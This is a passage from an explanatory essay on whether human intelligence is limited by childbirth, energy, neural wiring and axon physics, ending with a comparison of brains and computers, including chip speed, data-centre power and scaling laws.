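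Grunstra and colleagues expect only a weak link between pelvis shape and difficulty walking in living women, because selection has had at least four million years to remove pelvises that made walking difficult. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since finding no link would fit the theory almost as well.

There is better evidence for another drawback of wide hips. In an upright animal, the muscles across the bottom of the pelvis hold up the internal organs. Women with a wider birth canal are more likely to have incontinence or prolapse, in which an organ slips out of place. These conditions would have been much more dangerous before modern medicine. Pelvic size is only a minor cause, but even a small disadvantage could matter over many generations.

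Grunstra and colleagues concede that human pregnancy has not become shorter, so Washburn's explanation for helpless babies no longer has much support from either side. The main positions are now:

| Question | Dunsworth and colleagues | Grunstra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is human pregnancy unusually short? | No | No |
| Do wider hips make walking harder? | No good evidence | Probably, but only slightly |
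| Does a wider birth canal have other drawbacks? | Possibly | Yes, especially for the pelvic floor |
| What ends pregnancy? | The mother's energy supply | Not yet known |

They also disagree about why birth is difficult today. Dunsworth has since rejected the obstetrical dilemma altogether, and some critics attribute much of the difficulty to modern lifestyles and medical practices, such as poor birth positions. Grunstra and colleagues accept that such conditions matter. For example, a girl who was undernourished may grow up with a narrow pelvis, then eat better as an adult and have a large baby. But they don't think these conditions rule out an older evolutionary conflict.

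The two explanations could both be right. *Humans as inverted bats* argues that some researchers mistakenly treat them as rivals, when one may explain how pregnancy ends and the other why it evolved to end when it does. For instance, a lack of energy might trigger labour, while the pelvis explains why selection did not favour mothers who could feed an even larger baby.

### Why some births remain obstructed

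Labour is obstructed in about 3 to 6 per cent of births worldwide, usually because the baby's head or shoulders are too large for the mother's pelvis. Without medical care, this often kills both of them. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) explains why selection might not have made obstructed labour very rare despite these deaths.

Let D be the size of the newborn minus the size of the birth canal, measured in standard deviations. If D is above zero, the baby can't get out. Below zero, fitness rises with D, because larger newborns are more likely to survive and a narrower pelvis gives the organs better support. In one version of the model, fitness is

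W = 1 + 0.1D when D is zero or less

W = 0 when D is above zero

The best value for an individual is exactly zero, at the edge of the cliff. But D varies from birth to birth, so if the average were zero, half of all babies would be too large. Assuming that D follows a bell curve, the formula gives:

| Average D | Obstructed births | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.46 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.73 |
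| −1.7 | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| −2.5 | 0.6% | 0.74 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.70 |

Average fitness is highest when 4.5 per cent of births are obstructed. Moving the average from −1.7 to −2.5 would prevent most of the deaths from obstruction, but it would also reduce fitness by 0.08 in every birth that would have gone well anyway. Because there are so many more of these births, the small losses would together outweigh the lives saved.

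Men can make obstructed labour more common because they share most of the genes that affect head and pelvis size, but obstruction affects their own reproduction much less. When Mitteroecker and colleagues included men and assumed that a high D still benefited them, the same slope led to obstruction in 11.1 per cent of births.

In Mitteroecker and colleagues' model, weak selection for large babies or narrow hips would be enough to keep birth dangerous. They inferred the strength of that selection from the observed rate of obstruction rather than measuring it directly. Rates of 2 to 6 per cent imply that fitness rises by 0.05 to 0.13 for each standard deviation towards larger babies or narrower hips, which is plausible.

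The model also sets no maximum head size, since D depends only on the difference in size between the baby and the birth canal. If larger brains became more useful, heads and pelvises could grow together and leave D unchanged. Birth would limit brain size only if a wider pelvis had drawbacks of its own, so the dispute about walking and the pelvic floor matters here too.

### Are caesarean sections changing the balance?

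Caesarean sections effectively remove the cliff, so selection for larger babies and narrower hips can continue without the deaths that used to balance it. Mitteroecker and colleagues assumed that babies had been too large for the pelvis in 3 per cent of births and that half the variation in D is genetic. D would then rise by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, and the share of births in which the baby is too large would reach 3.6 per cent after two generations, an increase of 20 per cent. In the version that includes men, the increase would be only 9 per cent.

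Obstetricians criticised the prediction. Grossman, in *Are human heads getting larger*, objected that Mitteroecker and colleagues cite no evidence that newborns' heads have grown. He also pointed out that doctors perform more caesareans for other reasons, including fear of lawsuits and less training in the use of forceps. This second point doesn't count against the model, because they were predicting how often babies are too large, not how often doctors operate. Grossman's doubts about the cliff are more serious. Some babies can be born if the mother can push for longer, although the risk of injury rises, so fitness may fall steeply without dropping straight to zero. That would change the predicted figures but not the basic argument.

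The Skeptical OB's *Are C-sections changing the maternal pelvis* (2016), a critical blog post, argues that better nutrition is a much more likely cause of any change in less than a century. It also points out that babies often get stuck because of their position, not their size. An evolutionary increase from 3 to 3.6 per cent would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of diet.

A later test has the same difficulty. KLI's *Over the edge* (2026), a notice from the research institute where Mitteroecker is president, reports that a comparison of Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013 strongly supports the model. But the two groups differed in nationality and probably in diet, so a difference in fit between the groups need not be genetic.

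Mitteroecker, Windhager and Pavlicev (2017) argue in *Cliff-edge model predicts intergenerational predisposition to dystocia and Caesarean delivery* that a tendency towards obstructed labour should also run in families. *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’* reports that caesareans do cluster in American families. This is only modest support, because relatives may also share a hospital or an attitude to surgery.

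### Helpless babies and clever parents

Difficult births might even have caused brains to grow. In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed a cycle:

1. Helpless babies survive more often if their parents are intelligent.
2. Selection for intelligent parents leads to larger brains.
3. Babies with larger brains have to be born earlier, so they are more helpless.
4. More helpless babies need even more intelligent parents.

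Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, objects that the same model also allows brains to shrink. With smaller brains, pregnancy could last longer, babies would be less helpless and parents would need less intelligence. Nelson calculates that the early hominin *Sahelanthropus*, with an assumed pregnancy of 34 weeks, could have evolved either larger or smaller brains. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that something else must have started brain growth, and they claim only that such a cycle is logically possible.

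The cycle as described relies on large-brained babies being born early, which now looks doubtful, but it could work without shorter pregnancies. If the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits brain size at birth, adults with larger brains must have been born with a smaller share of their adult brain size, and so could have been more helpless as newborns.

Age at weaning fits Piantadosi and Kidd's theory less well. Nelson notes that humans stop nursing earlier than expected for a primate of our size, whereas more helpless babies might be expected to nurse longer. But other relatives may help feed human children, so early weaning doesn't show that they need little care. The theory has little direct evidence, so it mainly shows that difficult births need not stop brain growth.

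### Most brain growth comes after birth

A limit on the size of a newborn's head does not limit the size of an adult's brain, because the brain keeps growing after birth. If people were born with 40 per cent of their adult brain size, as chimpanzees are, a newborn brain of 375 cubic centimetres would grow to only about 940. Human brains reach about 1,350, more than 400 cubic centimetres larger, because they grow proportionally more after birth.

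Another 100 cubic centimetres of brain would not require a larger head at birth either. The brain now grows by about 975 cubic centimetres after birth, and that growth would have to increase by about 10 per cent. This would take extra food and possibly a longer childhood, the drawbacks that Isler, van Schaik and others emphasise. More growth after birth might also have a benefit. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* describes the common view that a brain which develops largely after birth can adapt to its surroundings and learn more.

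Late Palaeolithic people had larger brains than ours and were born without surgery. Their bodies were also larger, so their mothers may have had larger birth canals. Even so, today's average brain size can't be the largest that natural childbirth allows.

Birth could still have slowed the evolution of larger brains. If many genes that enlarge an adult's brain also enlarge a newborn's, selection for larger adult brains would have made labour more dangerous until other genes delayed more of the brain's growth until after birth or widened the pelvis. Deaths in labour are part of C(s) in the fitness formula, and they could have helped to stop brain size from increasing beyond about 1,400 cubic centimetres.

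## How close are neurons to their physical limits?

Even if food were plentiful and births were safe, a larger brain might think hardly any better than ours. Its neurons would be further apart, so they would need longer axons, which take up space, use energy and delay signals. Thicker axons would carry signals faster but take up more space. This is the strongest argument that human brains are near a design limit, and Hofman concludes from it that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". In the fitness formula, the argument concerns I′(s), the intelligence that the next gram of brain would add.

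### Why larger brains connect less

If each of U units in a network sends a link to every other unit, the number of links is

C = U(U − 1)

If every unit sends a link to every other, ten units need 90 links and twenty need 380, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the links. Connecting the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex this way would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ links, at least 250,000 times the number of synapses in the whole brain.

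Most pairs of neurons in a brain are therefore unconnected, and the unconnected share is greater in larger brains. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, but *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that human neurons don't receive more synapses on average. The share of the brain's neurons that can signal directly to any one neuron is therefore roughly a thousand times smaller in humans. Links between brain regions also become sparser, though much less so. According to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, the proportion of possible links that exist falls by about 30 per cent from mouse to macaque, and long links become especially rare.

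A few long links can still keep the parts of a large brain well connected. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal could reach up to a million modules (1,000 × 1,000) in two steps. He estimates that the average path between modules is about two steps. Folding the cortex also helps by bringing distant parts of the sheet closer together.

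Large brains also limit their wiring by specialising. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* finds that larger brains have more compact modules and that nearby regions communicate more efficiently. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that large brains' many specialised areas, and the division of work between their hemispheres, help them cope with the shortage of connections and are not signs of greater intelligence. If one hemisphere handles most of speech production, for instance, fewer long axons have to cross to the other side.

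Even with these savings, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. Werbos and Wack cite a survey of 59 mammal species in which white matter grew as grey matter to the power of 1.23, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. The smallest insect-eating mammals have less than 7 per cent as much white matter as grey, while whales and elephants have close to 80 per cent as much.

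### Faster axons take up more room

A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel the 4 centimetres between the parts of the human cortex that handle movement and touch, while crossing a synapse takes about 1 millisecond. If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, every distance would grow by 26 per cent, and the same trip would take nearly 19 milliseconds unless the axons carried signals faster.

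Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian. If a brain doubled in volume and kept its proportions, its axons would be 26 per cent longer, so their signals would have to travel 26 per cent faster to arrive in the same time. By this rule, each axon would need to be 59 per cent thicker, and it would use twice as much energy and take up more than three times as much space. The brain would then have to grow even more to fit its axons, which would make the distances longer again.

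Myelin, the fatty insulation around some axons, makes this problem much less severe. Signal speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to width, so an axon in the doubled brain would need to be only 26 per cent thicker and would double in volume, just as the brain does. Larger brains rely more on thick, insulated axons, and Hofman reports that the fastest ones carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. But most axons don't thicken enough to make up for the extra distance. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski points out that if all the axons between the hemispheres did, the bundle would push the hemispheres so far apart that the brain would gain nothing.

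Some evidence suggests that these delays affect thinking. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Scientific American's update of the earlier article, describes a study of 29 healthy people in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. In a 2014 study, people with shorter paths between areas had higher IQs. The first study was small, and neither shows that faster connections caused the better scores, but both results fit the idea that wiring limits intelligence.

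### How thin can an axon be?

Neurons could also shorten the distances by shrinking, but random electrical noise limits how thin an axon can get. An axon carries signals using ion channels, valves in its membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat makes individual channels open and close at random. The effects average out in a thick axon, but in a very thin one, a single random opening can set off a spike.

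Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres, but his published simulations suggest that noise only starts to become a problem around that width. A 2005 paper he co-wrote, quoted in the BioNumbers entry *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, found that accidental spikes became noticeable, meaning more than one every 50 seconds, at 150 to 300 nanometres. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports that an axon 200 nanometres wide produces about one accidental spike a second, and that communication breaks down only below 80 to 100 nanometres.

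Thin axons lose information well before that point. Over 2 millimetres of the simulated 200-nanometre axon, spike-timing errors grew from 0.38 to about 0.6 milliseconds, and the information in each spike fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Spikes rarely failed to arrive, and axons wider than 500 nanometres were reliable. Faisal and Laughlin found the same kinds of error in models of squid and rodent axons, and the errors persisted when they changed the properties of the membrane and its channels by up to half.

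The local axons of the cortex are about 300 nanometres wide on average. An axon a third as wide would take up only a ninth of the space, but it would be at the width at which signalling breaks down, and by Balasubramanian's rule its signals would be about 40 per cent slower. Cortical axons could perhaps be somewhat thinner, but not by much.

Some real axons seem to be thinner than the limit found in simulations. *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function* reports that bare axons in the mouse brain are about 60 nanometres wide between swellings of about 200 nanometres. Faisal and Laughlin simulated tubes of constant width, so their limit may not apply to this shape. Perhaps the swellings have enough channels to keep the signal stable, though someone would have to simulate a beaded axon to find out.

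### Three estimates of the best size

Three models combine such limits to estimate how large a brain could usefully become. The last column assumes a present brain volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres.

| Model | What reaches a maximum | Brain volume at the maximum | Compared with ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prothero and Sundsten | Room for axons to enter and leave the folds | 2,800 cm³ | 2 times |
| Hofman | Space for the parts of the brain outside the neocortex | About 3,500 cm³ | 2.5 times |
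| Cochrane and colleagues | Information processed per second | About 2,800 cm³ | 2 times |

In John Prothero and John Sundsten's 1984 model of cortical folding, which Hofman describes, the axons that connect a fold to the rest of the brain have to pass through the fold's base, which they called its window. As a brain grows, it fits in more cortex by folding more tightly, but tighter folds have narrower bases. The total window area peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres. A larger brain would have more cortex but less room for the axons that connect it, so its parts would work together less well and respond more slowly.

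Hofman's model is based on measurements of living monkeys and apes, including humans. With V for the volume of the brain, he found that

grey matter grows as V^0.985

white matter grows as V^1.241

White matter therefore takes up a larger share of larger brains. It makes up 22 per cent of a monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres and would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000. The space left for everything outside the neocortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, grows with brain size at first but peaks at 366 cubic centimetres, when the whole brain is about 3,575. It then shrinks, and would reach zero in a brain of about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

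Hofman assumes that the brain's processing capacity peaks at the size where the space outside the neocortex is largest, and he places humans at about two-thirds of that maximum. On that reading, our first 1,400 cubic centimetres provide 67 per cent of the maximum, or 4.8 percentage points per 100 cubic centimetres. The next 2,100 would add the other 33 per cent, at 1.6 points per 100. But the percentages in his graph measure the space outside the neocortex, not processing. A cortex plausibly needs the rest of the brain to support it, but Hofman doesn't show that processing capacity rises and falls with the size of that space.

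The position of the peak is also very uncertain. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent as 1.241, plus or minus 0.020. If we keep his curve fixed at 100 cubic centimetres and change only this exponent, the peak moves to about 2,500 cubic centimetres with the highest exponent and 5,400 with the lowest, both well above our present brain size.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, define intelligence as the amount of memory a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time. They look for the best balance between two delays. With few links, a signal has to pass through many synapses to reach the whole brain. With many links, it needs fewer steps, but the wiring makes the brain larger and the signal has further to travel. If each of M memory elements links to I others, the number of steps is log M ÷ log I. With 10¹⁵ elements,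 2 milliseconds per synapse and a signal speed of 10 metres a second, they get:

| Links per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Time crossing the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1 ms | 101 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (full connection) | 1 | 2 ms | 10,000 ms | About 10,000 ms |

A fully connected brain would be 100 metres across, or closer to 460 by the researchers' own formula. The human brain does far better because its two delays are about equal. When the researchers varied the number of links and the speed of the axons, they found a wide range of good designs. The human brain was 20 to 30 per cent below the best of these, which had about twice its volume.

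If our brains process 70 to 80 per cent as much information as the best design, doubling their size would add

1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 25 per cent

to

1 ÷ 0.7 − 1 ≈ 43 per cent

These are gains in information processed per second, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier estimate that doubling the brain would add 24 to 37 IQ points. Both suggest diminishing returns, though in the earlier estimate they were an assumption.

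Cochrane and colleagues are less consistent in their conclusion, where they put the brain within 10 to 20 per cent of its maximum, beyond which people would suffer physical or mental problems. If they mean processing, the possible gain falls to between 11 and 25 per cent. If they mean size, Turgenev's brain, about 44 per cent heavier than average, is a counterexample.

One of their calculations also overstates the benefit of a larger brain. They reason that axons twice as thick would carry signals twice as fast and fill four times the volume. The brain would then be 59 per cent wider, but signals would still cross it in about 21 per cent less time. However, axons in a wider brain also have to be longer, which makes the brain wider again. In a brain made only of axons, the final width would be twice the original, so signals would take as long to cross it as before.

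Some of their other figures are wrong. They assume that white matter fills about 90 per cent of the brain, when the human share is about 35 per cent, and that the brain gives off 50 watts, when it gives off 12 to 20. They anticipate this objection and argue that the plateau is so flat that such errors hardly affect the conclusion. This fairly defends the claim that we are near the top, but a flat plateau also makes it hard to say which size is best.

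In all three models, the best brain size is well above ours. This suggests that more tissue would still have helped when brains stopped growing, but that each added gram helped less than the one before. If so, a modest increase in food needs or dangerous births would have been enough to stop growth.

### Would a larger brain overheat?

A brain turns its energy into heat, which blood has to carry away. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that blood vessels take up about a fourteenth of the brain, and that this share doubles whenever the brain's diameter doubles. After three doublings, vessels would fill more than half the brain, but it would still have about 250 times as much working tissue as ours. The heart would not need to pump much harder, because each new level of larger vessels adds less resistance than the one before.

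They conclude that heat alone would not limit a brain until it had at least ten times the diameter of ours, or a thousand times the volume. Hofman reports this as ten times the present size, which is a much lower limit if "size" means volume. Both figures are far above the 3,500 cubic centimetres at which he expects wiring to become the problem. He also doesn't expect birth to limit brain size, since adult brains could grow larger without much change in development before birth.

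Blood supply may limit brains sooner than these calculations suggest. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, argue that the regions of the cortex that combine information from different senses grew faster than blood vessels could supply them with oxygen. The tissue then had to get some of its energy by breaking down glucose without oxygen, which yields 2 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per molecule of glucose instead of more than 30. But they also think that low oxygen helped these regions stay flexible and keep learning. Even if they are right, a larger brain might still evolve a better oxygen supply.

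### What the models take for granted

No living primate has a larger brain than humans do, so beyond 1,400 cubic centimetres Hofman's curve assumes that a bigger primate would follow the same trend. Whales and elephants, whose brains are much larger, don't follow it. On the curve, a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres would have more white matter than grey, but whales and elephants still have less. They show that a brain can grow past Hofman's maximum without filling up with white matter as fast as he predicts. However, they may manage this by connecting their regions more loosely, so a large brain may still have to give something up to avoid the wiring problem.

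Other mammals give little sign of an approaching limit. *Digitized endocasts and brains* finds that the neocortex's share of the brain's surface levels off at about 80 per cent, but brain size does not. In the wiring test described earlier, Venditti and colleagues found that grey and white matter, like the whole brain, grow more slowly with body size in large mammals. This would be surprising if the thickness or insulation of axons caused the slowdown. But the test concerned brain size relative to body size, so it doesn't rule out a wiring limit at some larger absolute size.

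The models also equate processing more information with being more intelligent. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while all of our behaviour expresses only about 10. Most of what a brain receives never affects what the person does, so a brain that took in 43 per cent more might not make better decisions. A brain could also make better decisions by using the same information more cleverly. Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores this possibility. The omission is large, since people with brains of the same volume differ by about 16 IQ points on average.

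A more basic assumption is that the design stays the same. Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve, but he sees no way to improve the present design in small steps. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth offers some support. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, but he says their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same arrangement, there may be little left to improve. But these lineages all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the similarity could show at most that this is a good way to arrange neurons.

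Changing the details of a design can also greatly change its limits, as the earlier comparison of rodents and primates showed. A rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh about 45 kilograms, according to Scientific American.

Laughlin, who has worked extensively on the physical limits of neurons, doubts that there is any hard limit on what a brain can do, so he expects diminishing returns. The models of brain size fit this view better than they fit a hard limit, especially the flat plateau in Cochrane and colleagues' model. Large brains may also have some economies of scale, because each signal can take more possible routes and so carries more information, and neurons can fire less often.

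### Parrots and crows

Birds are a good test of whether primates have packed their neurons as tightly as possible. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, including crows, have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams, a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's. Yet the macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the part that corresponds roughly to our cortex, while the monkey has about 1.7 billion in its cortex. Ravens have about 1.2 billion pallial neurons in a brain of 14 grams.

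These birds are also clever for their brain size. One crow, for example, bent a wire into a hook. Their small neurons therefore seem to work well. Those neurons rely on ion channels, as ours do, and face the same noise, so useful neurons can be packed more densely than they are in primates. Bird neurons may also use less energy. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found that a pigeon's neurons use only about a third as much glucose as a typical mammal's.

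At the macaw's average density, a brain of 1.4 kilograms would have about 210 billion neurons, roughly two and a half times as many as ours. But that brain would be nearly 70 times as heavy as a macaw's, and its longest connections would be about four times as long. The thicker axons needed to cover those distances would take up some of the space that the small neurons saved. No bird has had a brain near that size, so we don't know how much of the advantage in neuron count would remain.

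## Would minds not made of neurons meet the same limits?

A crow packs its neurons more tightly than a primate does, but it still has to feed them and rely on axons to carry signals. A computer has no neurons and doesn't need food, so many of the limits described so far may not apply to it. Carlsmith lists a brain's main constraints as cell count, energy, signal speed, firing rate, memory, the reliability of its parts, and how much information it can take in and send out. He thinks a system free of some or all of these could very likely learn and reason much better than people can. It is fairly easy to check whether machines escape these constraints, but harder to say whether that would make them more intelligent.

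### Which constraints does a machine share?

Bostrom compared brains with computers in a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Most of the figures below are his.

| Constraint | Human brain | Machine | Does the machine share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1.4 litres | A warehouse or larger | No |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts for a chip, a gigawatt for the largest sites | Only at a far higher level |
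| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second | Partly |
| Firing rate or clock speed | About 200 a second | About 2 billion a second | No |
| Working memory | Four or five items | No similar fixed limit | No |
| Lifespan | Decades | Hardware wears out, but its contents can move | No |
| Copying | Impossible | Fast and exact | No |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts must communicate quickly. Suppose that any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal covers 60 centimetres in half that time, so a ball of tissue could be 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, or about 80 human brains. But only the fastest axons reach that speed. At the 10 metres a second that Cochrane and colleagues assumed, the ball could be only 5 centimetres across. A human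 brain is larger than that, so exchanges between its distant parts take longer than 10 milliseconds at that speed. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives a maximum of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

Even so, machines don't escape delays completely. When a chip's clock ticks two billion times a second, light travels only 15 centimetres between ticks. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, Jacob Cannell points out that the fastest signals in both cover about 10 centimetres in one step. A machine the size of a warehouse therefore has to divide its work so that distant parts rarely wait for each other, much as a large brain does.

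Conventional computers also have a wiring problem, because they keep most of their memory away from the processor. Artificial neural networks store what they have learned as connection strengths. Cannell calculates that reading all the strengths in a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts, enough to run 15,000 brains. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to move this information.

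Working memory is hard to compare between people and computers because the four or five items that Bostrom says people can hold are meaningful chunks, such as a face or a phrase, while a computer's memory holds bits. He argues only that better hardware leaves room for a larger working memory, which might let a machine grasp at once a relationship that people have to work through in stages.

Long-term storage is easier to measure in a computer than in a brain. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, allow up to 10¹⁵, a million times as many, by counting one bit for each synapse. Even the higher figure is only 125 terabytes, which would have cost about $6,250 at the price they give for 2017. (They say $50,000, apparently because they treated bits as bytes.)

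The most important difference may be that digital minds can be copied. A copy starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a child inherits none of its parents' knowledge at birth. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their experience every hour, though he warns that they would have to store their memories in the same format. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that a digital mind might improve its own algorithms or design new mental modules.

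### Do faster chips think faster?

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. It allows that one neural operation might take a thousand transistor operations, in which case a chip switching a billion times a second would still be 10,000 times as fast as a neuron.

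But a chip needs many ticks of its clock to do anything useful. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the example of a language model running on Nvidia's A100 chip, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. The model's basic operation is to multiply two large grids of numbers, which takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is working efficiently. A typical model does about 200 of these multiplications in a row to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word:

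200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model therefore produces 50 tokens a second, or roughly 20 words, while a fast typist types about one. By this measure the machine is 20 times as fast, although its clock ticks millions of times as often as a neuron fires. The advantage is somewhat larger if we count consecutive steps. The model does 10,000 multiplications in a row each second, whereas Bostrom thinks the brain can't do much more than a hundred consecutive operations.

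These figures date from when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, and they reflect a choice about cost as well as a limit of the hardware. In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, but the reader estimated it could run about a million times as fast as a brain. The essay's author doubted it would be that fast, because signals would take too long to cross such a large area. Nobody has built such a machine, so the speed estimate is a rough guess. A much safer claim is that machines can already produce text faster than people can, and that engineers could make them faster still by spending more on hardware.

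### One data centre and fifty million brains

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 is Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At 20 watts each, the same power would run

1,037,000,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 52 million brains

The figure is an estimate of how much power the hardware can draw, and the site may use less at any moment. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

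A data centre can train a model, run several others and answer questions from a very large number of users at once, so the comparison with 52 million people's brains doesn't show how much power one artificial mind needs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds. A 1,000-watt oven uses 10,000 joules in that time, enough to run a brain for about eight minutes.

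Power is also an imperfect measure of computing. New Carlisle has the most power, but SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts, has the most computing capacity.

How much hardware one mind would need is hard to say, because the estimate depends on whether one counts processing power or memory. Cannell calculated that one graphics chip from 2021 had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which together could run about 1,000 copies. On his figures, the hardware would be used efficiently only if it ran about that many copies at once.

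Designers of machines have far more energy available than a hominin did. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while hominin brains took about three million years to triple in size.

### Can more resources buy more intelligence?

The argument for much more intelligent machines often goes like this:

1. The brain's size, energy supply and speed limit human intelligence.
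2. Machines can have far more of all three.
3. So machines can be far more intelligent than people.

The conclusion also requires the premise that some method can turn the extra resources into intelligence. A pocket calculator that ran a million times faster would still only do arithmetic.

Bostrom supports this premise by comparing people with chimpanzees. Small changes in brain volume and wiring produced an enormous difference in achievement, so he expects the much larger changes possible in machines to matter even more. But the earlier comparison of brain volume and test scores suggests that better wiring and culture probably explain much of that difference. If so, the difference is weaker evidence for what extra hardware alone can do.

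Carlsmith also points to the variation in ability among people. This variation shows that better-than-average minds are possible, but brain size explains very little of it, so it doesn't show that extra resources produce such minds.

Chess is a clear case of extra computation improving performance. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on home computers were weaker under the same time limits, but they could have played as well as Deep Blue with far more time for each move. The programs searched through possible moves, and a longer search found better ones. But this method was useless for anything except games of this kind.

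Training neural networks is a more general method. Cannell notes that their errors fall according to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation cuts errors by about the same proportion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the proportion is 20 per cent. Three such increases would then leave

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

of the original errors, so halving them would take a thousand times as much computation. These are steeply diminishing returns. A hominin could never have found a thousand times as much food, but machines may be able to afford increases on this scale. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, it would grow a thousandfold in just under six years.

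The power law makes the missing premise plausible but doesn't prove it. The errors are mostly wrong predictions, such as about which word comes next in a text, and halving them might improve reasoning a lot or only a little. The law also describes the kinds of networks people already know how to train, and it may not hold indefinitely.

Better methods might also make a machine more intelligent without extra resources. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest restricting an AI system's memory and processing speed so that it doesn't far exceed human abilities. But they warn that this would not be enough on its own, because a machine that thinks no faster than a person could still think much better.

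### Is the brain already as efficient as possible?

If the brain used its energy almost as well as physics allows, machines would have less room to improve on it. Cannell argued for something close to this. He started from Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, which at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny amount of energy. His argument then has three main steps:

1. A bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt to be reliable, because random heat would otherwise flip it too often.
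2. A signal loses about that much energy for every nanometre of wire it travels along, so the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.
3. Synapses do something like multiplication with noisy signals, which needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Together these total 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, so an ordinary computer that did the same work in the same way could, at best, use a fiftieth to a fifth as much energy.

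He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Energy use rises with speed, so a brain a thousand times as fast would need about 10 kilowatts. He thinks that for a brain limited to 10 watts, a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects all three steps. A computer could in principle recover some of the energy that holds a bit, so only about 0.02 electronvolts has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. A machine also doesn't have to multiply as a synapse does. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, while the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

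Cannell replied that he had been discussing conventional computers, which turn all of this energy into heat. He accepted that better designs are possible in theory but doubted they would be practical soon, and agreed that he should state the qualification more consistently. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether a limit on present engineering counts as a limit of physics.

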